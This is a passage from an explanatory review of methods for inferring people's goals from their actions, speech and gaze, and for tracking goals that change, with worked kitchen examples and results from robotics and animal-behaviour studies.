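2. Within that budget, they mostly explore promising situations. The chance of exploring one is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the cost that remains, and γ sets how erratic the search is.
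3. They carry out the partial plan they have found.
4. They plan again when it runs out or when something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each new observation, the observer extends only the plans that have run out and reweights every guess by how well it predicted what happened. The belief in a goal is the total weight of the guesses that contain it. The observer can also bring back a discarded goal if the person's position makes it plausible again.

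This saves a lot of computation, since the observer never plans much further than the person does. In the maze, the method took 0.86 seconds per step on average. The standard method, which assumes noisy actions and needs a policy for every goal in advance, took 154 seconds and still hadn't produced usable policies. Three quarters of the way through each run, the new method ranked the right gem first in 74 percent of cases, while the standard method did so in 33 percent, no better than chance. With 20 possible goals in the server problem, the figures were 87 and 5 percent. In the smallest problem, a taxi with three possible goals, the standard method did better at that point, with 92 percent against the new method's 67.

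Much of this advantage comes from finishing the computation in time. A version of the standard method that was given the character's whole path in advance reached 80 percent in the maze and 100 percent on the servers. But that version matched human judgement poorly. Eight people watched ten maze runs and judged which gem the character wanted. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method and 0.51 with the standard one. When the character turned back to fetch a second key, people changed their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one, as the new method did. The standard method still favoured yellow, because it treats undoing an earlier step as ordinary noise. This was a small pilot, but the turning-back example shows why the source of the noise matters.

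### When the observer is also a participant

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models a person and a robot working as a team as a single agent with one goal and one joint plan. For each possible goal, an observer multiplies in the likelihood of the person's actions and of the robot's, because both reveal the plan. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human observers.

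A robot on the team can't do this, because its actions depend on its own guess about the goal. Suppose someone making a parfait would expect the robot to keep still at each step with probability 0.8, and someone making a smoothie would expect it with probability 0.2 (invented numbers again). The robot starts with even odds between the two goals and keeps still for two steps. If it counts its own stillness as evidence, the odds on a parfait become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, even though the person has done nothing. The robot then sees no need to help, so it keeps still and becomes more certain with every step.

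*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes this failure and how to correct it. The robot multiplies in only the likelihood of the person's actions. It treats its own actions as interventions, which change the world but are not evidence about what led to them. Its actions still affect the inference indirectly. If the robot has just put a glass in front of the cook, it should judge the cook's next action by what someone would do with a glass in easy reach.

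### Adding what the person says

The method in that paper, CLIPS, combines actions with speech. It assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind and sometimes describes part of it. To find the probability of a sentence under a given plan, CLIPS runs the plan forward and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, while ignoring ordinary steps. It assumes that the person picks a few of these at random and puts them into words. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, then gives the probability of the exact words. Since several commands could lie behind one sentence, CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

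P(words | plan) = sum over commands of P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

In the kitchen example, suppose that a parfait plan has two jobs for the robot, fetching oats and fetching a spoon, and that the cook mentions one of them at random. The command to fetch oats then has probability 0.5. If the language model gives "Could you grab the oats?" a probability of 0.02 under that command and practically zero under the other, the sentence has probability 0.01 under the parfait plan. If it has probability 0.00001 under a smoothie plan, hearing it multiplies the odds of a parfait over a smoothie by 1,000, nearly as much as three glass actions in a row. Any exact sentence is improbable, but this doesn't matter because the change in the odds depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two plans.

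CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected remaining cost under its belief, so it can help before it is certain. In one maze problem with two red doors, a person asks it to unlock a red door, and it chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. In a simulated household, a person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that the person wants three of each.

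The tests covered 30 maze problems with four possible gems and 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. The table gives the average belief in the true goal and the length of the joint plan relative to the one CLIPS produced.

| Evidence used | Belief in true goal, maze | Belief in true goal, household | Plan length, maze | Plan length, household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
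| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

In the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone was hardly better than guessing among four gems. The 100 people who judged the same maze problems averaged 0.67, and their inferences had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS. The researchers wrote many of the problems to make the words or the actions ambiguous, so the gap between the rows is probably larger than it would be in everyday use. The partner was a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. Real people judged the scenes but never worked with the assistant. CLIPS also goes through every goal and plan on its list, which would become too slow with a long list.

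### What different cues add

Inverse planning can use any cue if the assistant can estimate how likely that cue would be under each goal. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) used movement and gaze. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards items in a container, with six possible targets. The system multiplied the probability of each target by the likelihoods of the joystick's direction and the person's gaze, given that target. As its estimate became more certain, the system took over more of the steering.

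The new method reached 90 percent confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. People picked up each item in 4.4 seconds with it, compared with 11.2 seconds under a distance-based method that was given the target from the start and 24.7 seconds under another distance-based method. But every trial of the new method used both cues, so we can't tell how much gaze contributed.

Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that movement and gaze are independent once the goal is known. But people tend to look where they are steering, so the cues partly repeat each other. If each has a likelihood ratio of 12 but they are the same piece of evidence, the assistant computes a probability of 0.993 when it should be 0.923.

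**Motion and object choice.** When a hand starts to move, it could be reaching for almost anything, and once the target is obvious, there is little time left to help. Robohub's *Estimating manipulation intentions to ease teleoperation* describes a system that combines hand motion with gaze to recognise 12 intentions, such as picking up a particular object. Half a second before the end of a movement, the system had a prediction with over 90 percent accuracy for at least 70 percent of observations. That leaves enough time to adjust a robot's grip, but not to fetch an item. The object a person chooses is a slower cue, and it is more informative when fewer goals require that object.

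**Gaze.** People often look at an object before they reach for it. In *MoGaze* (2020), choosing the object closest to the person's line of sight predicted their goal better than neural networks that used both gaze and body position. This method worked best about half a second before the person picked up the object.

A robot can use that head start. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) built a robot that serves smoothies. Its 24 customers wore eye-tracking glasses and ordered from a menu of 12 fruits. The robot moved towards the fruit it expected the customer to order, but waited for the spoken order before grasping the fruit. It predicted the right fruit 56 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 13 percent by chance. The average time from order to grasp fell from 8.8 to 6.3 seconds.

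When the customer had glanced at the fruit they then ordered, the system predicted the order correctly 78 percent of the time. In about half of its wrong predictions, it had no record of the customer looking at the fruit they ordered. Huang and Mutlu suggest that some customers had already chosen during the previous order, and that the eye tracker missed some glances. One customer found it "freaky" that the robot seemed to guess what they wanted.

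Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2HOI*, trained the same vision-language model with and without gaze data to isolate the effect of gaze. The model saw one second of first-person video and predicted what each hand would do in the next second, including the object, the purpose and any destination. It got everything right in 72.7 percent of cases without gaze and 82.3 percent with it. Simply marking where the person was looking with a dot on each frame raised the figure to 80.9 percent. Peng, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *In the Eye of MLLM*, also found that adding gaze to the prompt helped models answer questions about intent in longer first-person videos. The gain measured in *Gaze2HOI* applies only to the next second, though, and the cook could still be making either dish even if the model correctly predicts that they will pick up the yogurt.

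In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested inference about what a person wants from an assistant in smart glasses. At Meta, 348 people wearing camera glasses acted out 165 scripted scenarios, which produced 29 hours of usable first-person video. In one scenario, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and has another item in front of them. The correct inference is that the wearer wants to know whether that item can be recycled.

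When the four options were similar, people chose the right goal 93 percent of the time and the best model 84 percent. When the options were dissimilar, people scored 97 percent and the best model 91 percent. The comparison used only recordings that annotators had labelled very consistently and in which the goal could be worked out from video and audio alone, which probably raised both scores.

Models did much worse when they had to state the goal in their own words than when they chose it from four options. The best model, GPT-4.1, produced relevant goals only 55 percent of the time, as judged by another language model. The judge agreed with human raters 77 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do. The gap between choosing and stating a goal is still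 informative, because a real assistant rarely gets a list of options that includes the right answer.

The benchmark also included speech, the contents of apps such as calendars and messages, and a history made up of descriptions of the wearer's earlier recordings. Each helped in scenarios where it was relevant. Speech helped the most, while the apps and history contained a lot of irrelevant material. Removing that material raised scores by up to 12 percent for apps and 5.6 percent for history. History works much like a prior. If someone usually follows a stretching routine after exercise, a workout that has just ended makes that goal more likely. However, the participants acted out scripted goals, and people going about their own business may show their goals less clearly.

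Facial reactions and physical corrections are responses to the assistant's last action, so they are only indirect evidence about the person's goal. If the robot reaches for the blender and the cook frowns, the cook may want a parfait, or the robot may be about to knock over the milk. Pushing the robot's arm towards the glass is more specific, because it shows a direction as well as an objection, but the cook could still be trying to save the milk. A smile can be mere politeness, like the thanks that shoppers gave Kongsilp's assistants after failed attempts. Huang and Mutlu leave facial expressions to future work. *Beyond Explicit Instruction*, by Scheuerman, Mcgarry and colleagues, describes a more general difficulty with using implicit feedback to infer high-level actions from low-level data such as eye movements and user activity.

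**Inaction.** Waiting and staying silent can count as evidence about a person's goal, like any other action. In the model that Ying and colleagues use, the person very probably speaks if the plan contains something for the robot to do, and very probably stays silent if it doesn't. If "very probably" means 0.9 (an invented figure), silence is nine times as likely when the goal needs no help as when it does. But silence isn't evidence about the goal if the person thinks the robot is switched off.

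## Tracking a goal that may switch at any moment

The fixed-goal calculation gives every action the same weight, however long ago it happened. Suppose the cook does ten things with the blender, then decides to make a parfait and starts using the glass. Each glass action cancels only one blender action, so the assistant needs ten glass actions to return to even odds and an eleventh to favour the parfait. By then the cook has probably finished it. The assistant takes longer to detect a switch when the person has pursued the old goal for longer.

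If the assistant assumed the goal couldn't change, it would take ten blender actions and three glass actions as evidence of a careless cook who wants a smoothie. To react sooner, it has to allow for the possibility that the cook's goal may have recently changed.

### Letting belief leak between goals

The usual way to do this is to add a switch probability, the assumed chance at each step that the person's goal changes. The update then has two steps. Before it considers the new action, the assistant moves a little belief from each goal to the others:

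predicted belief in goal = sum over earlier goals of P(goal now | earlier goal) × old belief in earlier goal

It then applies the new action as in the fixed-goal calculation, with the predicted belief in place of the old one.

With two dishes and a switch probability of 0.05, the predicted belief in the smoothie is 0.95 times the old belief in the smoothie plus 0.05 times the old belief in the parfait. A belief of 0.989 therefore falls to 0.940 before the cook's next action.

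This is a hidden Markov model. The goal is hidden because the assistant sees only actions, and the model is Markov because the probability of the next goal depends only on the current one.

The table shows how the belief that the goal is the smoothie changes over four actions, starting from 0.5. The invented probabilities are the same as before (0.60 for the right container and 0.05 for the wrong one).

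| Action | Fixed goal | Switch probability 0.01 | Switch probability 0.05 | Switch probability 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blender | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Blender | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.974 |
| Glass | 0.923 | 0.823 | 0.566 | 0.232 |
| Glass | 0.500 | 0.271 | 0.096 | 0.041 |

After the fourth action, the fixed-goal method favours no goal, while the method with a switch probability of 0.05 gives the parfait a probability of about 0.9. Allowing for switches changes the estimates little while the actions all fit the same goal, but changes them a lot once the actions conflict.

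It also limits how confident the assistant can become. At a switch probability of 0.05, the predicted odds on the smoothie can never exceed 19 to 1. Two glass actions in a row are therefore enough to favour the parfait, however many times the cook has used the blender.

Actions that fit both dishes now change the belief too. With a switch probability of 0.05, three trips to fetch berries lower the belief that the cook is making the smoothie from 0.989 to 0.856, because the cook could have switched dishes on any trip.

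### What a faster reaction costs

The third row of the table would look the same if the cook still wanted a smoothie and had reached for the wrong container. With a switch probability of 0.05, one such slip lowers the belief in a smoothie from 0.989 to 0.566, because the two explanations have similar weights. The weight is 0.940 × 0.05 = 0.047 that the cook still wants a smoothie and slipped, and 0.060 × 0.60 = 0.036 that the cook now wants a parfait.

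The next action usually makes the goal clear. If the cook goes back to the blender, the belief in the smoothie recovers to 0.938, and if they use the glass again, it falls to 0.096. But an assistant that changes course straight after the first glass action does so while the odds are still close to even.

Suppose the assistant reports a goal change as soon as the parfait becomes more probable than the smoothie. At a switch probability of 0.20, it reports a change at the first glass action. This catches a real change immediately but also raises a false alarm at every slip, and in this example a person making a smoothie slips about once in 20 actions. After a long run of blender actions, the assistant needs two glass actions in a row to report a change at a switch probability of 0.01, and three at 0.001.

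When the evidence is this strong, a cautious setting adds little delay. Assuming that switches are ten times rarer adds only about one action, because each glass action changes the odds by a factor of 12. If each action only doubled or halved the odds, the same assumption would add three or four actions.

The switch probability also depends on how often the assistant updates. With one update per cooking action, a probability of 0.05 means people keep a goal for 20 actions on average. With ten updates a second, it would mean they change dishes every two seconds on average.

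### Helping someone steer a robot arm

*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) applies this update to shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot blends in its own steering. The arm moved in six dimensions but the joystick had three axes, so people constantly had to switch between control modes. The possible goals were the objects the person might want to reach or, in one task, places to pour or put something down. The probability of switching goals was 0.1, split equally among the other goals.

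The full method combined the robot hand's distance from each object with the user's joystick commands. It used distance because people are more likely to want an object if the robot's hand is already near it. It treated each command as a noisily rational choice, which counted in favour of an object if it agreed with what the robot would have done to reach that object. A simpler version used distance alone.

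The robot's share of the steering depended on the gap between its beliefs in the two likeliest goals. It gave no help if the gap was below 0.3, and above that its share rose with the gap, up to 70 percent. This suits goal changes, because the gap has to close before a new goal can overtake the old one. If the belief shifts gradually, the robot hands back control before it starts steering towards the new goal.

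Jain and Argall compared their method with two others. The "amnesic" method used only how close each object was at that moment. The "memory-based" method assumed a single fixed goal and used the whole path so far. It favoured objects for which that path, plus the shortest route from there to the object, was hardly longer than the direct route from the start.

Twelve people with no experience of robot arms watched 30 recorded movements and called out which object they thought the arm was heading for. The target changed partway through eight of the recordings, and people were right for less of the time in those. The full method was right for more of the time than people were, whether or not the target changed, partly because people often said they weren't sure.

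The same twelve people then steered the arm themselves in four tasks. Each task had one extra trial in which they had to change their goal midway. After a change, the memory-based method often gave a high probability to the wrong object. The full method had a significantly lower log-loss, a score that penalises giving the true goal a low probability. When the goal stayed the same, the memory-based method was right slightly more of the time, but the difference was not significant. The memory-based method was also the quickest to start helping. This fits the kitchen example, in which allowing for switches makes the assistant slower to become certain.

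Both versions of Jain and Argall's method shortened the tasks significantly compared with unassisted steering. But everyone did the unassisted trials first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, ran a larger test with 24 people without motor impairments and six with spinal cord injuries, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths into a one-dimensional command. After a goal change, the full method had a significantly lower log-loss than the memory-based one in three of the four combinations of group and device. For the three joystick users with motor impairments, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Every method did worse when the goal changed than when it didn't.

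For some disabled users, inferring the goal was harder from the joystick than from the sip-and-puff device, even though the joystick can express more. Jain suggests that tremor or limited hand movement made the joystick signals noisier. Such noise makes goal changes especially hard to detect, because a sudden jerk of the stick could be a tremor or a move toward a new target. Jain therefore fitted β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the best action, to each person separately. Using someone else's β made the inferences significantly worse.

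The distance-only version also handled goal changes better than the memory-based method. Since both relied on distance, this suggests that allowing for switches helped. But neither study varied the switch probability, so we don't know how much it contributed or whether 0.1 was a good choice. People also changed goals when told to, so they may have moved to the new target more decisively than someone having second thoughts.

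### Estimating when the goal changed

A hidden Markov model gives the current probability of each goal, but these probabilities alone don't show when the current goal began. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method for estimating this in data of any kind. The method maintains a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change.

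With each new observation, a run either continues or ends. The chance that it ends is the hazard rate, which can depend on how long the run has lasted:

hazard at length τ = P(a run lasts exactly τ) / P(a run lasts at least τ)

For each run length, the method asks how well the data since the start of that run predict the new observation. It then splits the weight in two:

weight of the run continuing = old weight × P(observation | data in this run) × (1 − hazard)

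weight of a new run = sum over all runs of old weight × P(observation | data in that run) × hazard

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Each possible run is in effect a separate fixed-goal calculation that leaves out everything before the run starts.

The same approach works in the kitchen example. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 and that, after each change, the new goal is equally likely to be either dish. Half of the changes then bring back the same dish, so the switch probability is 0.05. After two blender actions and one glass action, there is a 55 percent chance that the current run goes back to the first action and a 39 percent chance that it began with the glass action. After a second glass action, those chances are 16 and 67 percent. The belief in the smoothie is 0.096, as before, but the assistant now also has an estimate of when the change happened,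 which it can use to decide which past actions still count.

The hazard rate creates the same trade-off between detection delay and false alarms as the switch probability does. A constant hazard of 1/λ means that runs last λ steps on average, and *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes the method as more sensitive when λ is smaller. A varying hazard can be more realistic, because people seldom abandon a recipe seconds after choosing it and are almost certain to move on once the dish is finished.

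Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock market returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the estimated changes lined up well with visible jumps in the measurements. They compared the other two results with historical events such as the 1973 oil embargo, but they did not measure detection delay or false alarms.

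Their assumptions also fit drilling better than cooking. They treat the observations within a run as independent draws from one distribution, but a recipe has an order, and a cook who has just poured yogurt is less likely to pour it again next. They also assume that what comes after a change is unrelated to what came before, but a cook who gives up on a smoothie will probably choose something that uses the fruit already on the counter. A hidden Markov model can account for this by making some switches more probable than others.

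### Abrupt switches and slow drift

Some of the things people want change gradually. Suppose that someone likes a little more honey in their breakfast each day, so that the ideal amount rises by a hundredth of a spoonful at a time. There is no moment of change to detect, so the assistant needs an estimate that keeps moving:

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (latest observation − old estimate)

Here μ is the learning rate. If μ shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, the estimate is a plain average of all the breakfasts. If μ is constant, each breakfast counts for less as it gets older. With μ at 0.1, an observation loses 10 percent of its remaining weight every day. After 100 breakfasts, the plain average is about half a spoonful behind the person's taste and still falling further behind, while the estimate with the constant rate stays about 0.09 of a spoonful behind.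 Son and colleagues discount old preference labels on the same principle.

A constant learning rate handles abrupt switches less well. If the person suddenly gives up honey, the estimate closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each day, so after a week it is still almost half the old amount. A larger μ would make the estimate react faster, but also make it react more to accidental spills. Intermediate values also mean different things for quantities and for goals. Half a spoonful is a reasonable amount of honey for someone whose taste is drifting, but a belief of 0.5 each in a smoothie and a parfait expresses doubt about which one the person wants, not a desire for a mixture. The next few actions can resolve that doubt.

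The boundary between the two methods isn't strict. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use a constant learning rate to follow a reward that jumps at random moments. Their observer watches other learning algorithms try to maximise the reward and infers it from their steps, without being given the switch probabilities.

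Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse three cases, in which the reward jumps more slowly than the observer learns, at about the same speed, or faster. They find the middle case the hardest to analyse. In that case, the estimate's long-run behaviour remains random and switches along with the reward, whereas in the classical theory it follows a smooth, predictable path. The method's intended applications are also very different from kitchen tasks. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents it as a way to infer the goal of an adversary's adaptive sensor, such as a radar.

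A household assistant might need both a slow average to track lasting preferences, such as sweetness, and a switching model to track today's dish. With the average alone, it would take several breakfasts to notice that the cook is making a parfait.

### How people judge a changing goal

Baker and colleagues tested whether people watching someone else allow for goal changes in a similar way. Their participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. The researchers compared people's judgements with those of four models. All four assume noisily rational choice, but they make different assumptions about the goal:

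- The fixed-goal model allows one destination per path and explains any detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model is a hidden Markov model in which the destination can switch after each move.
- The subgoal model allows one stop on the way to a fixed destination.
- The last-move model considers only the latest move. It is the extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which the goal at each step has nothing to do with the one before.

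In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 partial paths and rated how likely each destination was at the point where the dot paused. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each destination was to have been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete trips to the same destination and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's.

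| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model was the best match in the first two experiments. In the first, its lead over the last-move model was statistically significant but tiny, because most of the paths pointed clearly to one destination and the two models gave similar results.

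The models differed on a small group of paths in mazes where the wall had a gap. In one of these, the alien walked around the wall, although the gap was a shortcut to destination B. Its next few moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because the alien had passed up the shortcut. The last-move model didn't use that earlier evidence and rated the two about equally. When the alien then took one step clearly towards B, people changed their answer to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goal model matched people closely at both points, because it kept the old evidence while the new moves were ambiguous and overrode it when they weren't. Baker and colleagues call this an "adaptive forgetting factor".

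The goal-change parameter that best matched people's answers was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. These values aren't directly comparable with the switch probabilities above, because at a value of 1 the next goal doesn't depend on the current one and can be the same. If all three destinations are equally likely to be the next goal, 0.25 corresponds to a switch probability of about 0.17.

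The two experiments gave different numbers even though the paths came from the same set and mainly the question had changed, which is a reason not to use either number for a robot. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking about earlier goals may have led people to expect changes. They had also told participants in the second experiment that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The numbers also describe what observers expect of dots in a maze, not how often cooks change dishes.

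In the third experiment, some aliens made a detour through the same spot on every trip, wherever they started. People concluded that the alien meant to visit that spot and predicted that it would go there again. The changing-goal model treated each detour as another change of mind, so it predicted further arbitrary changes on the next trip. The subgoal model predicted people's answers well, including how their confidence grew with each repeated detour.

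People therefore seem to choose between these explanations according to what they have seen. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable the aliens' movements were under each model, without using people's answers. The movements were most probable under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third. In each experiment, the same model also best matched people's judgements.

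## Learning from data how goals switch

Every calculation so far has required someone to specify which goals are possible, how likely each action is under each goal, and how often people switch. A designer can make up this information for two breakfast dishes, but hardly for a whole kitchen. The alternative is to learn it from data, which involves two separate problems. In the first, researchers have recordings of behaviour with no notes on what anyone wanted, and they try to recover the goals and when they changed. They can study the whole recording and take as long as they like. In the second, they need a detector that reacts within a fraction of a second, while the person is still moving, but they can train it beforehand on examples in which they know when the goal changed.

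### Several rewards in one recording

Inverse reinforcement learning means fitting a reward function to observed behaviour. The standard form fits a single reward to the whole recording and so mixes up old and new goals, but newer methods allow more than one. Researchers have tested several of these methods on the same data from mice exploring a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and there was water at the end of one path. A thirsty mouse tends to go to the water and later return home, so its goals change without an experimenter's instruction, unlike those of the people in Jain and Argall's robot-arm study.

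Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that what a mouse wants changes smoothly. Their reward is a blend of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a fixed value:

reward at location s and time t = w₁(t) × map₁(s) + w₂(t) × map₂(s) + …

Only the weights, w, change over time. Each weight is its previous value plus a small random step, on the grounds that thirst and tiredness change slowly compared with individual decisions. The blend also leaves far fewer numbers to estimate than a separate reward for every cell and moment would. In a simulated grid of 25 cells and 50 time steps, two maps and their weights take 150 numbers instead of 1,250. For the thirsty mice, the method found a "water" map and a "home" map. For ten other mice that weren't thirsty, it found an "explore" map.

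However, all the runs share the same weights, so a smooth curve can be the average of sudden changes that happened at different times. For example, if half of the mice abruptly turn for home after 100 steps and the other half after 200, the model gives some weight to both maps between those times, although each mouse wants only one thing.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume sudden changes instead. At each step a mouse pursues one of a few rewards, which they call intentions, and switches between them as in the hidden Markov model of the kitchen example. But their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, also learns the rewards and the switch probabilities:

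1. Start with rough guesses for both.
2. For each action, calculate the probability that the mouse was pursuing each reward, using the actions before and after it.
3. Re-estimate the switch probabilities. If the mouse spent an expected 40 steps on one reward and left it an expected two times, the new switch probability is 0.05.
4. Refit each reward, counting each action in proportion to its probability from step 2.
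5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Step 2 uses hindsight, which a live assistant doesn't have. In the kitchen example with a switch probability of 0.05, the probability that the cook still wanted a smoothie was 0.566 after the first glass action. A second glass action lowers the probability for that earlier moment to 0.15. A recording can therefore show more clearly than live observation when a goal changed.

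Zhu and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated character that sets out for the far corner of a grid and may give up when it runs into a barrier. Given enough runs, the method predicted new ones almost as well as the character's true policy did. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning improved only slightly when it could use a second map, and letting its weights change faster barely helped. On 200 runs by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, Zhu and colleagues' method again predicted held-out runs better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning did. It found a "thirsty" intention that led straight to the water and a "tired" one that led back to the entrance. Mice were more likely to switch from the thirsty intention to the tired one than the other way round.

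They conclude that step changes describe the mice better than smooth change does, but the comparison only partly supports this. On the grid, their method already did better when both methods had a single reward, which they attribute to a better way of solving for rewards. Their method also estimates the timing of switches separately for each run, whereas the dynamic method uses one time course for all runs.

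A third experiment suggests that the "intentions" this method finds are not always goals. Mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded side changed once a mouse was doing well. The method found three intentions: repeating what had just worked and changing sides after an error (86 percent correct), choosing at random after an error (64 percent), and deliberately trying the other side (56 percent). But the mice presumably wanted water throughout, so these were strategies for reaching one goal, and a switch between them was a change of plan.

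### Switches that depend on history

In a hidden Markov model, a mouse that has just begun to look for water is as likely to give up as one that has searched for five minutes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) presents SWIRL, a method that adds recent history to the description of the current state. The number of states quickly becomes unwieldy as the history gets longer. With 127 locations, there are 16,129 possible pairs of successive locations and more than two million triples.

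Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network instead. At each step the network in their method, PRISM, reads the location and the action, updates an internal summary of the run so far, and gives each intention a weight. PRISM then combines the weight with how well that intention's reward explains the action:

probability of intention ∝ network's weight for it × P(action | its reward)

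It refits the network and the rewards in a loop like the one above. Training on the mouse data took about five minutes on a laptop.

To test the memory, the researchers simulated a character that gets frustrated. Each barrier raises its chance of switching goals by 15 percentage points, up to 90 percent, and the barrier count resets to zero after a switch. Over 1,024 runs, PRISM predicted new behaviour best, and in a sample run its estimate tracked the hidden count. Its error for the "give up" reward was 5.60, against 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a method that fits only one reward. But the one-reward method had the lowest error for the "reach the corner" reward (2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM).

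The mouse data were 238 stretches of 500 steps each from the ten thirsty mice. The mice could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so the time since the last drink mattered. PRISM found three intentions (water, home and explore), and its switches lined up with visits to the water and the entrance. The researchers had added a penalty for rapid switching. On held-out data, PRISM's log-likelihood was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73. If these are averages per action, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of about 52 percent, and SWIRL about 48 percent.

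Part of that lead may be artificial, because PRISM's network receives each action as input before the model is scored on it. The score measures how well the model fits the behaviour, not how well it forecasts the next move. The score also kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, up to the maximum of six, so it doesn't show how many goals a mouse has. They chose three intentions partly because SWIRL's main results used three.

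They also ran PRISM on BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people steering robot arms. Without any labels, it divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, gripping, carrying and idling, and did so consistently across objects and rooms. But someone who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to the sink has one goal throughout and several subgoals. With five or more intentions, PRISM began to pick out brief adjustments of the gripper. The method finds stretches of behaviour that a single reward explains, so a researcher still has to decide whether the goal changes between one stretch and the next.

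PRISM needs a finite list of states, so the researchers had to sort the camera images into 2,048 clusters. The method in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) has a similar limit, since it models continuous movement but can recover rewards only in discrete settings. PRISM also needs complete recordings. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could in principle run live, and it fitted the data about as well, but its rewards were harder to interpret.

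### Many rewards for the same behaviour

A reward that fits the behaviour isn't necessarily what the mouse or the cook wanted. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem gets worse if rewards can change, because the ambiguity can then arise at every time step. They build on an earlier result about noisily rational behaviour. Pick any numbers at all for V, the value of being in situation s at time t. There is then a sequence of rewards that produces exactly the observed behaviour:

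reward for action a = ln P(a | s, t) + V(s, t) − γ × expected V at the next step

Here γ is the weight given to the future. Suppose a cook is 12 times as likely to walk to the fridge as to stay at the counter, and γ is 1. If the two places have equal value at the next step, the reward for walking must be about 2.5 higher than the reward for staying, because ln(12) is about 2.5. If the fridge's value at the next step is 2.5 higher than the counter's, the two rewards are equal. The cook behaves the same way in both cases. Since V can be different at every step, rewards that change all the time could even explain the behaviour of a cook who never changes their mind.

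Shehab and colleagues narrow this down by looking for the sequence with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that one unchanging reward can explain. It marks a switch at the start of that stretch and repeats the search on what is left. Each check amounts to solving a set of linear equations. They prove that no other sequence can explain the behaviour with fewer switches, essentially because each stretch extends as far back as possible.

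Several rewards may fit the same stretch of behaviour, and a switch may have happened later than the algorithm estimates. Behaviour can also change while the reward stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recovers a single fixed reward from an agent whose behaviour changes because it is still learning.

The algorithm also needs a huge number of runs, and a cook making breakfast once supplies only one. In a simulated grid with 25 cells, 50 time steps and five switches, it found all five switches from 8,000,000 runs, 3.5 on average from 1,000,000, and only 1.1 from 200,000. It never reported more than five, so with too little data it undercounted the switches. It needs so many runs because it has to estimate the probability of every action in every cell at every time step, and the goal has to switch at the same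 times in every run.

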